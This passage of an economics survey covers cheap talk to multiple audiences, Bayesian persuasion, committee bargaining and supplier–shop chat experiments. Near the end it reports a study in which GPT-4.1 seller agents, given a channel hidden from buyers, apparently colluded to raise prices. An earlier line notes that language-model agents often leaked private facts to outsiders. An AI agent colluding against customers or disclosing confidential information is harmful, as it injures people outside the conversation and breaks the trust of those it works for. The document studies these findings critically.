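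The guarantee covers only complete honesty. With two states, the speaker in a pure-strategy equilibrium reveals either everything or nothing, but with three he can reveal one state and not distinguish between the other two. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that this partial honesty can be an equilibrium in private with each listener but not in public, which McLean calls mutual subversion.

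In her example, an organiser seeks sponsors for one of three projects, and only he knows which. If Ana knows the truth, her response is worth 2 to him for project one, 1 for project two and −3 for project three, which she would try to stop. Ben has the opposite tastes, so his responses are worth −3, 1 and 2.

In private, the organiser can tell Ana that he is running project one when he is, and otherwise stay vague. If vagueness leads her to prepare help for project two, he has no reason to do otherwise. Likewise, he can reveal only project three to Ben. In public, though, naming either project one or project three would give him 2 − 3 = −1, so he would rather be vague about both.

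The organiser might try revealing only project two, which both sponsors accept. But then the sponsors would infer from a vague statement that he was running one of the other two. If Ana responded by preparing to fight project three, an organiser running project three would get −3 from her and at most 2 from Ben. He would do better to claim that he was running project two, which brings him 0, so that claim isn't credible either. Partial honesty does carry over to a public meeting if the organiser would reveal the same project to both sponsors in private.

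### When the speaker prefers to say nothing

All five cases have an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and nobody listens, so the table shows only where honest talk is possible. Farrell and Gibbons argue that honest talk will usually occur where it can. A speaker could interrupt the babbling to point out that he gains from being believed if he is telling the truth, but would gain nothing if he were lying. The listeners could check this against his payoffs, so it would be strange to ignore him.

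The argument can fail when Ana and Ben would lean in opposite directions if they heard nothing. Suppose that a boss is about to promote Ana (state 1) or Ben (state 2), and that the loser would prefer to leave the firm. The boss wants both to stay. If he announces his choice, the announcement is credible, and his payoffs can be the same as in mutual discipline. He gets 3 because the winner stays and −1 because the loser leaves, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, and each candidate values the chance of promotion enough to wait, both stay and he gets 3. Farrell and Gibbons therefore expect that such a speaker may refuse to make public statements and talk only in private, where everyone knows that his words mean nothing, although both candidates would prefer an announcement.

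### A public statement followed by a private word

*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and listeners respond with a figure, to compare public and private talk in more detail. In this version, the adviser wants both listeners to choose exactly the number he has seen, but each listener wants to choose that number plus their own bias.

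In private, the adviser tells each listener as much as he would if the other did not exist. In public, if he cares equally about both, he behaves as though he faced one listener with their average bias. If Ana's bias is 0 and Ben's is 0.5, he can privately tell Ana the exact number but can tell Ben nothing. In public he can't tell either of them anything, because their average bias is 0.25, the level at which cheap talk stops carrying information. If the biases are −0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0, so he can announce the exact number in public, although neither listener would believe him in private. Broadly, a speaker prefers private talk when the average bias is large, and public talk when the average is small but the listeners' biases are far apart.

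He can sometimes do better by using both channels. Suppose that Ana's bias is 0 and Ben's is 0.25, and that the adviser's score is minus the sum of the two squared errors, so that 0 would be perfect:

| Channel | What the adviser reveals in his best equilibrium | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | The exact number to Ana, nothing to Ben | −0.146 |
| Public only | Whether the number is above 0.75 | −0.135 |
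| Both | To everyone, whether the number is above 0.732; if it is, the exact number to Ana alone | −0.129 |

Goltsman and Pavlov establish only that the last of these beats the other two channels, not that it is the best possible combination. It works because the adviser tells Ana less than he could. Suppose the number is exactly 0.732. If he says "low", Ben's figure will be 0.12 lower than the adviser wants, and if he says "high", it will be 0.38 higher. But after "low", Ana will assume that the number is around the middle of the low range, 0.37 away from the truth, whereas after "high" he could tell her the exact number. The sum of the squared errors is the same either way, so he has no reason to misreport. If he always told Ana the exact number, a misleading public statement would not make her figure any less accurate, and Ben would have no reason to believe it.

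In this example, combining the two channels improves on the best public statement by only about 4 per cent. But some combination of the two beats public talk alone whenever Ana's bias is close enough to 0 and Ben's is between −0.5 and 0.5, but not exactly 0.

When both biases are 0.25, neither public nor private messages alone can convey anything, but a combination can. The adviser publicly announces whether the number is extreme, meaning below 0.021 or above 0.932. If it is, he privately tells Ana which end it is. This raises his score from −0.292 to −0.266. Goltsman and Pavlov compare this to a firm that meets its lender in private only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders can see that the two meet but not what they discuss, so the meeting is a public message. If the firm could hide the meeting, shareholders would learn nothing from it. Whether a speaker can inform anyone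 can therefore depend on whether others see that a private message was sent.

### The model in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases on 48 Princeton students. The computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the speaker, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". In the first part, participants played 18 rounds in pairs, with six sets of payoffs. In the second, they played 20 rounds in groups of three, and the speaker had to send both listeners the same message. Each three-player game combined two of the two-player games, so the researchers could measure the effect of the extra listener. Participants changed partners and roles every round and knew the payoffs of everyone in their group.

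The table shows the percentage of messages that were true and the percentage of public messages that listeners acted on as if they were true. "Ana" and "Ben" stand for the two listeners' positions.

| Case | True, to Ana alone | True, to Ben alone | True, in public | Ana believed in public | Ben believed in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 96 | 72 | 92 | 97 | 17 |
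| Mutual discipline | 43 | 63 | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Subversion | 97 | 72 | 80 | 22 | 69 |
| No communication | 72 | 63 | 56 | 55 | 70 |

In theory, the three public figures should be 100 in the first three rows. In the last two they should be 50, because a message that carries no information is true half the time and matches the listener's action half the time.

The speakers followed the theory well in most respects. With mutual discipline, they told the truth in about half of the private rounds and in 94 per cent of the public ones. One-sided discipline and subversion differed only in the speaker's gain when Ana was right, which was 25 points in the first and 10 in the second. In both, the speaker lost 15 points when Ben was right. Speakers told the truth less often when the gain was 10, as predicted, but they still told it 80 per cent of the time, well above the predicted 50. Battaglini and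 Makarov also found some reluctance to lie in the games for pairs, where 60 per cent of messages were true when the speaker's and the listener's interests conflicted.

The listeners strayed further. With one-sided discipline, participants in Ben's position believed only 17 per cent of the messages and mostly bet against what they heard. Yet 92 per cent of the messages were true, so believing every one would have won 92 per cent of rounds. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these participants saw that the speaker wanted them to be wrong and overlooked the larger stake that kept the speaker honest with Ana. That can't be the whole explanation, because listeners who faced the same conflict with the speaker in private believed 56 per cent of messages.

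Listeners improved with practice, especially where they had been making the most mistakes. In the games where Ben had a conflict with the speaker but the group as a whole did not, the extra error of participants in Ben's position, measured as distance from the predicted behaviour, was about 0.59 in the first round of the second part. By the twentieth, according to the fitted trend, it was about 0.23. The published version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), concludes that departures from the theory tend to disappear with experience. That looks a little optimistic, since a good part of the error remained after 20 rounds. The paper also reports that some people were consistently truthful as speakers and trusting as listeners.

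The experiment supports the theory's claim that a second listener changes what the speaker says, but gives weaker support to its claim that listeners notice the change. Discipline helps only listeners who realize that the speaker has a reason to be honest with someone else. In a simulation, each agent's prompt would therefore have to state who the other recipients of a message are and what they want.

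Listeners who learn more do not necessarily end up better off if they affect each other's payoffs, a case that Farrell and Gibbons's model excludes. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters ran an experiment in which an established firm could understate the size of its market to two potential entrants. The firm's messages were more truthful than standard theory predicts, and the entrants used the information, but entry and payoffs were no better than they could have been without communication.

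### A speaker who commits to a rule

In all of these models, the speaker decides what to say after learning the truth. If he can instead commit in advance to a rule about what listeners will see, he may be able to persuade people who know exactly what he is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and believes at the start that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. She convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when exactly undecided.)

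If the prosecutor's statements were cheap talk, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and always acquit. But in this model he chooses an investigation and the law obliges him to report its result, whatever it is. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. His best choice is one that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. The probability of a "guilty" report is then

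0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

and the defendant is guilty in half of those cases, since 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

Now suppose that two judges hear the case independently and the prosecutor needs only one of them to convict. If both see the same report, they decide alike, and the probability of conviction stays at 0.6. It can't be higher, because a judge convicts only if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Wrongful convictions can therefore be no more probable than rightful ones, which have a probability of at most 0.3.

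That limit applies to each judge separately, however, and the prosecutor can use it twice. He commits to sending separate reports as follows:

| Defendant | Probability | Judge A's report | Judge B's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.3 | "Guilty" | "Guilty" |
| Innocent | 0.3 | "Guilty" | "Innocent" |
| Innocent | 0.3 | "Innocent" | "Guilty" |
| Innocent | 0.1 | "Innocent" | "Innocent" |

Each judge receives a "guilty" report with probability 0.6, and half of those reports are about guilty defendants, so each judge convicts after receiving one, as before. The two judges never convict the same innocent person, so the probability that at least one convicts is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9.

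If the prosecutor needed both judges to convict, separate reports would do worse than a shared one. They would succeed only when the defendant is guilty, which has probability 0.3, while a shared report would succeed with probability 0.6. If he wanted as many votes to convict as possible, the choice would not matter, since the expected number is 1.2 either way. A majority vote among three judges falls between needing one judge and needing all of them. The prosecutor can mislead two of the three at a time, choosing each of the three pairs with probability 0.15. Each judge belongs to two pairs and so is wrong with probability 0.3, as the limit allows. The majority convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 if all three see the same report.

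Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, solve this problem for larger groups, where a sender wants people to adopt a product. When each additional adopter is worth more than the last, the sender should make favourable recommendations coincide as far as possible, as the prosecutor should when he needs both judges. They also find the best rule when each additional adopter is worth less than the last and only the number of adopters matters, and they establish when a public signal does as well as private ones. According to *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), they also have an explicit solution for a sender who needs a supermajority when there are only two states.

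The sender's commitment is a strong assumption. If a prosecutor could secretly withhold an unwelcome report, the prosecutor's communication would be cheap talk. The assumption is easier to satisfy in a simulation, where the designer can write the disclosure rule into the code that builds each agent's observations. Researchers have done this to test such rules on language-model agents.

Private signals also have to stay private. If the judges compared reports before deciding, a judge holding "guilty" who learned that her colleague held "innocent" would know that the defendant was innocent, because a guilty defendant always produces two "guilty" reports. Only the 0.3 of cases with two "guilty" reports would then end in a conviction, so the scheme that gave 0.9 would do worse than a public report. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) examines what a sender loses when signals leak this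 way. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies arrangements between fully public and fully private, where a channel can reach some listeners but not others. Leaks are a practical concern with language-model agents, which often repeated private facts to outsiders in Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios. A designer who wants to test separate signals on such agents would have to stop them from talking to each other before they decide.

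## Committees that bargain in public or in private

In the cheap-talk models, the speaker knew something about the world that the listeners did not. The members of a committee dividing a sum of money may all know the same facts, such as the size of the sum and how many votes a proposal needs, but they do not know what the others intend or how little the others would accept. They can learn this by talking. If two members of a three-member committee can also talk in private, they may strike a deal that the third discovers only at the vote.

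### Dividing 60 tokens again and again

*Durable Coalitions and Communication* (Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, 2016) compared committees that could talk publicly, privately or not at all. Each three-member committee divided 60 tokens (worth $3) in every period. The computer picked one member at random to propose a division, and all three voted. If at least two accepted, the proposal took effect. Otherwise the previous period's division applied again or, in the first period, a division the computer had chosen at random. After each period the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five periods on average.

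Game theory does not settle what such a committee will do, because very different patterns of behaviour can be equilibria. Suppose the members are Ana, Ben and Cleo, and everyone expects each proposer to take everything. The default gives Ana all 60 tokens, and Ben, the new proposer, proposes all 60 for himself. Cleo gets nothing now and expects the same future payoffs either way, so she has no reason to vote against him. If she votes yes when indifferent, the proposal passes, and the next proposer can take all 60 tokens in the same way.

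Now suppose that everyone expects pairs to last. Ana and Ben get 30 tokens each and Cleo gets nothing. Ben can expect 150 tokens over five periods, the average length of a game. If he accepts a better offer from Cleo, the pair breaks up, and the next proposer picks a new partner at random. Ben has a two-thirds chance of being in the new pair, so he can expect 100 tokens, or 80 after allowing for the chance that the game ends first. Even if Cleo gave him all 60 tokens this once, his total would be 140, so he does better to stay with Ana. A new lasting pair with Cleo would also bring him 150, so he would gain nothing by switching.

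An equal division among all three is harder to explain. It gives each member 100 tokens on average, and Ana and Ben could both do better by excluding Cleo, who cannot outvote them. It can still last if the members care enough about each other or about fairness, or if they punish anyone who abandons it, for example by sharing the tokens between the other two from then on.

Since theory allows all of these outcomes, cheap talk can help members settle on one. Baron and colleagues also expected the outcome to depend on whether members talked in public or in private. If Ana suggests 30-30-0 to Ben in private, only Ben learns that she is willing to cut Cleo out. If she suggests it in public, she may look selfish to both, and Ben may be embarrassed to agree in front of Cleo.

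### What the channel changed

The experiment had 120 participants, all Columbia University students, in six sessions, two for each treatment. Of these, 33 could not communicate, 45 could send only private messages, and 42 could send only public ones. Everyone played four games, each with a new committee. In the treatments with communication, members could chat from when they learned who the proposer was until he submitted a proposal or two minutes had passed. A private message went to one member, and the third member could not see that it had been sent. A left-out member was like Cleo, who does not see the harbourmaster take Ana aside, except that she knew from the rules that such messages were possible.

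The table shows how participants divided the tokens in the last three games, after they had one game to learn. Each figure is a percentage of all outcomes in that treatment.

| Division | No talk | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member gets at least 50 tokens | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Two members get most of the tokens | 27 | 51 | 4 |
| Two members get most of them, in equal shares (included above) | 11 | 34 | 2 |
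| Every member gets at least 10 tokens | 71 | 45 | 95 |
| Every member gets 20 (included above) | 49 | 31 | 90 |

Private talk made deals between two members nearly twice as common as they were without talk, and public talk almost eliminated them. Baron and colleagues used rank-based Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney tests and found that, in the two main categories, results with each kind of talk differed from results without talk at the 5 per cent significance level. The pattern also held when they moved the boundaries between categories.

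The tests make the results look more certain than they are because they treat each committee in each period as a separate observation, 1,052 in all. A committee that repeats the same division for ten periods has hardly made ten independent choices. Each treatment had two sessions, so a habit that spread within one session could also have affected the figures. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4 and 51 per cent.

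Participants seem to have learned some of their behaviour during the first game. When the researchers included that game, equal divisions between two members were about as common with public talk (9 per cent) as without talk (12 per cent). With public talk, these divisions became rare only later, when most committees routinely divided the tokens equally among all members.

Without talk, a proposer got about 7 tokens more than the other members on average. Public talk reduced this advantage by about 6 tokens, while private talk made no significant difference to it.

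The channel also affected how long an agreement lasted. A division that favoured two members carried over unchanged to the next period 17 per cent of the time without talk and 58 per cent of the time with private messages. With public messages, only seven such divisions could have carried over, and none did. Divisions that included everyone carried over 68 per cent of the time without talk, 69 per cent with private messages and 93 per cent with public ones.

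Baron and colleagues also ran regressions that accounted for differences in game length. Compared with no talk, private talk made two-member coalitions last about two periods longer, and public talk made three-member coalitions last about three periods longer. Both effects were significant at the 1 per cent level. These tests are more conservative than the earlier ones because they account for similarities among coalitions within the same committee.

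### What the members wrote

The researchers searched the messages for key words and proposed divisions. Appeals to fairness appeared in 6 per cent of private messages and 5 per cent of public ones. Talk of deals differed much more between the channels. Words such as "alliance", "trust" and "team" appeared in 12 per cent of private messages but only 2 per cent of public ones, and suggestions of a 30-30-0 split appeared in 4 per cent and 1 per cent. Public talk therefore probably favoured equal division mainly by discouraging members from arranging other splits.

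In the private treatment, committees were more likely to include everyone in the division in periods when someone wrote about fairness or suggested 20-20-20, and less likely when someone suggested 30-30-0. Suggestions of 30-30-0 were more common both when two-member coalitions formed and when they broke up. In the break-ups, the excluded member probably made one of the pair the same offer that had created the pair. In the public treatment, once participants had played a game, message content no longer predicted whether a division would include everyone.

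Members also got more tokens when others sent them messages. In the private treatment, a proposer kept about 1.1 more tokens for each message received from another member and about 1.4 fewer for each message sent. Other members got about 2.4 more tokens for each message the proposer sent them.

Baron and colleagues think fairness explains the equal divisions better than fear of punishment does, because words such as "betray", "cheat" and "revenge" appeared in no more than 2 per cent of messages and were not associated with equal division. But members can fear retaliation without mentioning it, particularly if they have seen it in an earlier game. The participants also chose what to write, so the figures cannot show whether a message caused a division or announced one that the sender had already decided on. An experimenter would have to control the messages to find out.

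### Buying a vote once

In *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014), each committee divided its money only once, and letting members talk made the division less equal. Groups of five students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided 250 tokens by majority vote. If a proposal failed, the sum shrank by 20 per cent and the computer picked a new proposer at random. After each game the participants moved to new groups.

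Under the standard theory, a rejection would leave 200 tokens for five members with equal prospects, so each could expect 40. The proposer needs two other votes, so he should offer two members 40 each, give the others nothing and keep the remaining 170. Talk should make no difference. A member might promise to accept 30, but he would still vote against it because he could expect 40 by waiting.

When committee members could not communicate, proposers kept an average of 110 tokens in the last five of 15 games. When members could send messages to anyone they chose before the proposal, the average rose to 144, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. Experience alone did not have this effect. Proposers in another group, which played 30 games without communicating, kept only about 105 tokens in the second half.

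The messages show how talk helped the proposer. In 93 per cent of the conversations in the last five games, at least one member named the number of tokens that would buy his vote. The most common price was 50, but some members asked for only 30 and others for as much as 75. A proposer who could not talk to the members risked offering 40 to someone who wanted 60, so he had to be generous to be safe. Talk let him choose the members who asked for the least, and the others learned to lower their prices.

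A regression confirmed that members who asked for less were more likely to get a share. But once it controlled for whether a member's price was among the two lowest, the price itself had no significant effect. Members who had been left out in one game tended to ask for slightly less in the next. Members who received at least the price they had named voted yes, as promised, 96 per cent of the time.

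Members could write to the whole group, but almost all of this bargaining was private. Fewer than 10 per cent of the messages that named a price went to everyone, probably because a public bid shows the other members exactly what they have to beat. By the end, fewer than 5 per cent of participants were appealing for fairness in any given game.

Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, found the same competition in groups of three who divided $30 by majority vote. These groups also divided the money only once, and they lost no money if a proposal failed. In the "closed door" treatment, the proposer could write to each voter separately, but the voters could not write to each other. Proposers kept an average of $19.00 in the last five rounds, compared with $14.60 when no one could communicate and a predicted $20. By the second round, a voter urged the proposer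 to give the other voter nothing in 88 per cent of conversations.

In a sample conversation in Baranski and Kagel's online appendix, the proposer told a voter that her rival would let him keep $17, and she offered to let him keep $18. He replied that the rival had now gone to $20 and asked if she could beat that. She offered $21 and got the remaining $9. She could not check what the rival had said, as she could have if the messages had been public. Proposers generally did not exploit this, at least in five-member groups, where Agranov and Tergiman report that they did not lie to members about how little the others would accept.

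In Baranski and Kagel's experiment, proposers nearly always turned down voters who asked for $3 or less when the other voter asked for more, because voters who asked for very little were more likely to vote no anyway. Voters who got exactly what they had asked for rejected the proposal 17 per cent of the time, much more often than in the five-member groups. A rejection did not reduce the money in this game, but it destroyed a fifth of the money in the five-member game, which may be why those members kept their word.

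Voters could protect themselves by agreeing not to undercut each other. Baranski and Kagel let 27 participants do this in an "open door" treatment, which added private messages between voters and a public channel. In 19 cases, the two voters agreed to reject the proposal and settled how they would divide the money afterwards. In 12 of these, one of them instead accepted the proposer's offer, which averaged $12.10. Proposers kept $17.60, somewhat less than with closed doors, but the difference was no longer significant when the test allowed for similarities within sessions.

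### When every vote is necessary

In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) repeated their five-member experiment with 155 students, changing only the voting rule so that all five members had to accept a proposal. The proposer is now predicted to offer each of the others 40 tokens and keep 90. The table shows the results for the last five games.

| Measure | No talk | Talk |
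|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share in first proposals | 68 tokens | 51 tokens |
| First proposals that divided the money equally | 7.5% | 88% |
| First proposals that failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the original money that members received | 85% | 99% |

Nearly every committee that could talk quickly agreed on 50 tokens each. Without talk, proposers asked for more than the others would accept, and the committees lost much of their money to rejected proposals. In the opening game without talk, 44 per cent of first proposals divided the money equally, but equal division became less common as proposers gained experience.

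Talk reduced the proposers' demands but had little effect on their earnings. Once delays are counted, proposers received an average of 52 tokens without talk and 49.5 with it, a difference that is not significant. The best-paid of the other members received 40 without talk and 49 with it. Most of this gain came from money that committees would otherwise have lost to delay. The exact significance levels should be treated with some caution because each treatment had only three sessions, but the effects on equal division and delay in these games are very large.

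The members also switched channels without being told to. About 90 per cent of the non-proposers who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group. About 80 per cent of the relevant conversations included an appeal to fairness, and in 21 per cent a member asked for something for himself.

### Why talk has opposite effects

Under majority rule, a proposer in a five-member committee needs only two of the other four votes. The proposer can replace anyone who demands a large share with someone who asks for less, so each member has a reason to privately offer their vote for a smaller share. When all five votes are necessary, nobody can be replaced, so members gain nothing by undercutting each other. They can publicly demand equal shares to show the proposer that a greedy offer will fail. Members therefore choose private messages under majority rule and public messages under unanimity.

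The voting rule could still explain the outcomes by itself, with the choice of channel merely following from it. Agranov and Tergiman (2016), in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, tested this by keeping the competition for votes but requiring all messages to be public. Members then competed less and the outcomes were more equal. This agrees with the public treatment of Baron and colleagues, where two members could always have outvoted the third but rarely did. It also suggests that adding a public channel achieves little while members can still write privately, since the majority-rule groups had a public channel and hardly used it. Language-model agents can also make private deals for votes, so a simulation designer's most important decision may be whether to allow private messages at all.

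Private talk raised the proposer's share in the experiment where the committee divided money once, but in the repeated game it left the proposer's advantage unchanged and made equal sharing between two members more common. Group size cannot explain the difference, because Baranski and Kagel's committees also had three members. A better explanation is that a proposer in the repeated game needs the same partner again. If Ana keeps 44 tokens and gives Ben 16, Cleo can easily win Ben over in the next period, but a pair that shares equally is harder to break up. In a single vote, Ana can pay Ben as little as he will accept, because there is no next period. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including who could write to whom, so only a direct comparison could confirm this explanation.

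In all these experiments, the people who might lose from a private deal were members of the committee and would have seen a public message proposing it. Openness protects outsiders less, and firms may use open talks with each other to keep prices high.

The board game Diplomacy also relies on private bargaining. Its seven players compete for territory and, in the "full-press" version described in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), can exchange private messages before issuing orders.

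## Firms that talk: a supplier with two shops, and sellers in an auction

Customers are rarely included when firms discuss prices. Economists have studied these discussions by having people play a supplier and two shops and, more recently, by having language models play the sellers in an auction.

### A supplier who cannot make a believable promise

In *Communication in Vertical Markets*, Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016) had people play a market game with one supplier and two competing shops. The supplier offers each shop a number of units for a fixed fee. Each shop sees only its own offer and either accepts or rejects it. The shops then sell all the units they accepted, at a price that depends on the total number. Production costs nothing.

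| Units on sale | Price per unit | Shops' combined takings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 |

Two units is the monopoly quantity, the total that brings in the most money. Four is the competitive quantity, which two independent firms would reach if each chose its output as the best response to the other's.

Suppose Ana and Ben run the shops. The supplier wants to sell each of them one unit for 50, the most a shop can resell it for. If Ana and Ben could both see both offers, neither would lose money by accepting, and the supplier would earn 100.

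When the offers are secret, the supplier can earn even more by cheating Ben. He sells Ben one unit for 50 and offers Ana three units for 53. If Ana thinks Ben has one unit, she expects four units to go on sale at 18 each. Her three would bring in 54, so she accepts. The supplier earns 103, Ana earns 1, and Ben loses 32 because he sells his unit for only 18.

Ben can foresee this, so he won't pay 50 for one unit. The shops are safe from secret deals only at the competitive quantity, where each buys two units for 36 and takes in 36 by selling them. Neither shop could take in more with a different quantity while its rival has two, so the supplier gains nothing by making one of them a special offer. He has no competitors, but he earns only 72 instead of the monopoly profit because neither shop can believe his promises about the other.

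This result depends on what Ana believes when she gets an unexpected offer. Above, she assumed that Ben's offer was still the usual one, an assumption economists call passive beliefs. If she instead has symmetric beliefs, she assumes that the supplier has offered Ben the same as her, so she expects six units to go on sale, half of them hers. The two shops together can never take in more than 100, so her half is worth at most 50, and she refuses to pay 53. If both shops reason like this, the supplier can't profit from a secret deal, and the monopoly outcome is stable. Game theory does not settle which belief Ana should hold, because the unexpected offer never arrives in equilibrium.

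Martin, Normann and Snyder ran this game without communication in 2001, and neither belief alone explained the results. They proposed that some shops hold one belief and some the other. The supplier may then do best by offering two units for more than 36 and accepting that some shops will refuse, which was the most common pattern they saw.

### Private and open chat

The later experiment had 285 participants in 16 sessions in Düsseldorf, four for each treatment. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds but changed partners every round. In one treatment they could not communicate. In the other three, they could type messages for 60 to 90 seconds before the supplier made his offers:

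- With private chat, the supplier had a separate conversation with each shop. The shops could not write to each other or see what he wrote to the other.
- With open chat, every message appeared on all three screens.
- With a choice of channels, participants could use either kind of chat, and the recipients could see which one a message came through.

No message was binding, and the offers themselves stayed secret in every treatment. The published version of the study, *Communication in vertical markets* (Moellers, Normann and Snyder, 2017), gives these averages for all 15 rounds:

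| Measure | No talk | Private chat | Choice of channels | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units offered | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Rounds with exactly two units offered | 30% | 48% | 71% | 79% |
| Offers accepted | 70% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Supplier's profit | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
| Shops' combined profit | 23.0 | 31.4 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Consumer surplus | 39.7 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 17.1 |

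Without talk, the supplier offered 1.68 units more than the monopoly quantity. Private chat removed 42 per cent of this excess and open chat removed 76 per cent. Participants took a few rounds to learn to use the chat, and in the last ten rounds these figures rose to 51 and 89 per cent. In those rounds, shops accepted 92 per cent of offers with open chat and 72 per cent without talk.

In an open chat, the supplier can describe both offers in front of both shops, so neither has to guess what he is telling the other. He could still break his word, but he offered the shops equal quantities in 88 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent without talk.

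The effect of private chat is harder to explain. Ana can ask the supplier to promise that Ben will get only one unit, but she can't check whether he keeps the promise. The shops received equal quantities in 63 per cent of rounds, no more often than without talk, so private chat probably did not work by convincing the shops that they were being treated equally. Moellers and colleagues suggest that some suppliers may have felt bad about breaking an explicit promise.

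Open chat more than doubled the shops' profit, while the supplier's fell slightly, a drop significant only at the 10 per cent level. This surprised the researchers, who later attributed it to bargaining. Without talk, the supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and should be able to charge 50 for one unit. In private chat he bargains with one shop at a time over 50, and an equal split gives him 25 from each. In open chat all three bargain together over 100, and an equal split gives him 33.3, or 16.7 from each shop.

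The average fees for one unit were 33.3, 26.9 and 23.7, falling in the predicted order but by less than predicted. But another standard method of dividing gains, based on the Shapley value, predicts that the fee rises from 25 in private chat to 33.3 in open chat. Since the researchers chose their explanation after seeing the results, it still needs testing on new data.

When participants could choose a channel, someone wrote openly in 95 per cent of rounds and privately in 58 per cent, and the outcomes were closer to those of open chat. By contrast, committee members competing for a share under majority rule bargained almost entirely in private, because they wanted to undercut each other unseen. A shop worries mainly about what the supplier is telling its rival, and only open chat can relieve that worry.

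Participants still made side deals. In rounds with private messages, the supplier offered 0.59 more units, and his share of the profit was 16 percentage points higher. The shops started private conversations more often than the supplier did, although shops as a group did worse in those rounds. Participants chose when to write privately, so the messages may not have caused these differences. Some plans failed because one shop tried to arrange to sell the whole quantity itself, but nothing stopped the supplier from selling to the other shop too.

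### The customers outside the chat

With open chat, the firms gained about as much as their customers lost. Compared with no talk, the firms' combined profit rose by 21.2, and consumer surplus, which is what customers were willing to pay minus what they paid, fell by 22.6. Private chat raised profit by 14.2 and lowered consumer surplus by 5.6, though the drop in surplus was not significant. Profit and consumer surplus together came to 108.0 without talk, 116.6 with private chat and 106.6 with open chat. The total was highest with private chat because it led to fewer refusals and left average sales almost unchanged.

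No one in the experiment played a customer, and the computer calculated the price from a fixed schedule. The open chat was public to all three firms in the group, but a customer would not have seen it. A channel is therefore public only to particular people, and a simulation designer who adds customers as agents has to decide whether they can read the chat. In the labelling scheme of Kovařík and colleagues, the chat would be an observation marked with the names of the three firms.

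Letting customers listen would not necessarily protect them. Moellers and colleagues point out that firms could restrict output through public announcements as well as in a closed meeting. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, an extra listener changes what a speaker says only if the speaker cares how that listener reacts, and firms have little to fear from customers who can only pay the going price. Firms would have more reason to care about a competition authority. A supplier who talks to one shop does not break antitrust law, but a conversation that includes competing shops might attract the authority's attention.

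### Five sellers with their own channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market in which the customers were agents too. In each of 30 rounds, five sellers each had one lot of metal to sell, which cost them $80, and five buyers each valued a lot at $100. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 played all ten. Every round, each seller could post an asking price and each buyer a bid. The software paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the average of the two if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Everyone could see the posted prices and past trades.

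In one condition, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it at the start of the next round. Buyers did not receive these messages, and their prompts did not mention that sellers could communicate. Like Cleo when the harbourmaster speaks to Ana unseen, the buyers could not take any agreement among the sellers into account. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without it. The table gives the averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

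| Measure | With seller channel | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trade price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk to each other. The price intervals overlap between $88.06 and $89.69, which weakens the case for a difference but does not rule it out. Testing the difference directly is fairer. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, the $2.81 price gap has a standard error of about $1.50, so its 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to nearly $6. The channel probably raised prices, but ten sessions per condition are too few to be sure. The $162 profit gap has a standard error of about $140, so the experiment does not show whether the channel helped or hurt the sellers.

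If the channel did lower profits, it was probably because sellers made fewer sales. Dividing total profit by average margin suggests they sold very roughly 40 lots with the channel and 80 without it, out of a possible 150. Sellers who hold out for a high price lose trades when buyers hold out too. The firms in the supplier experiment did not face this risk, because the computer sold everything the shops had accepted.

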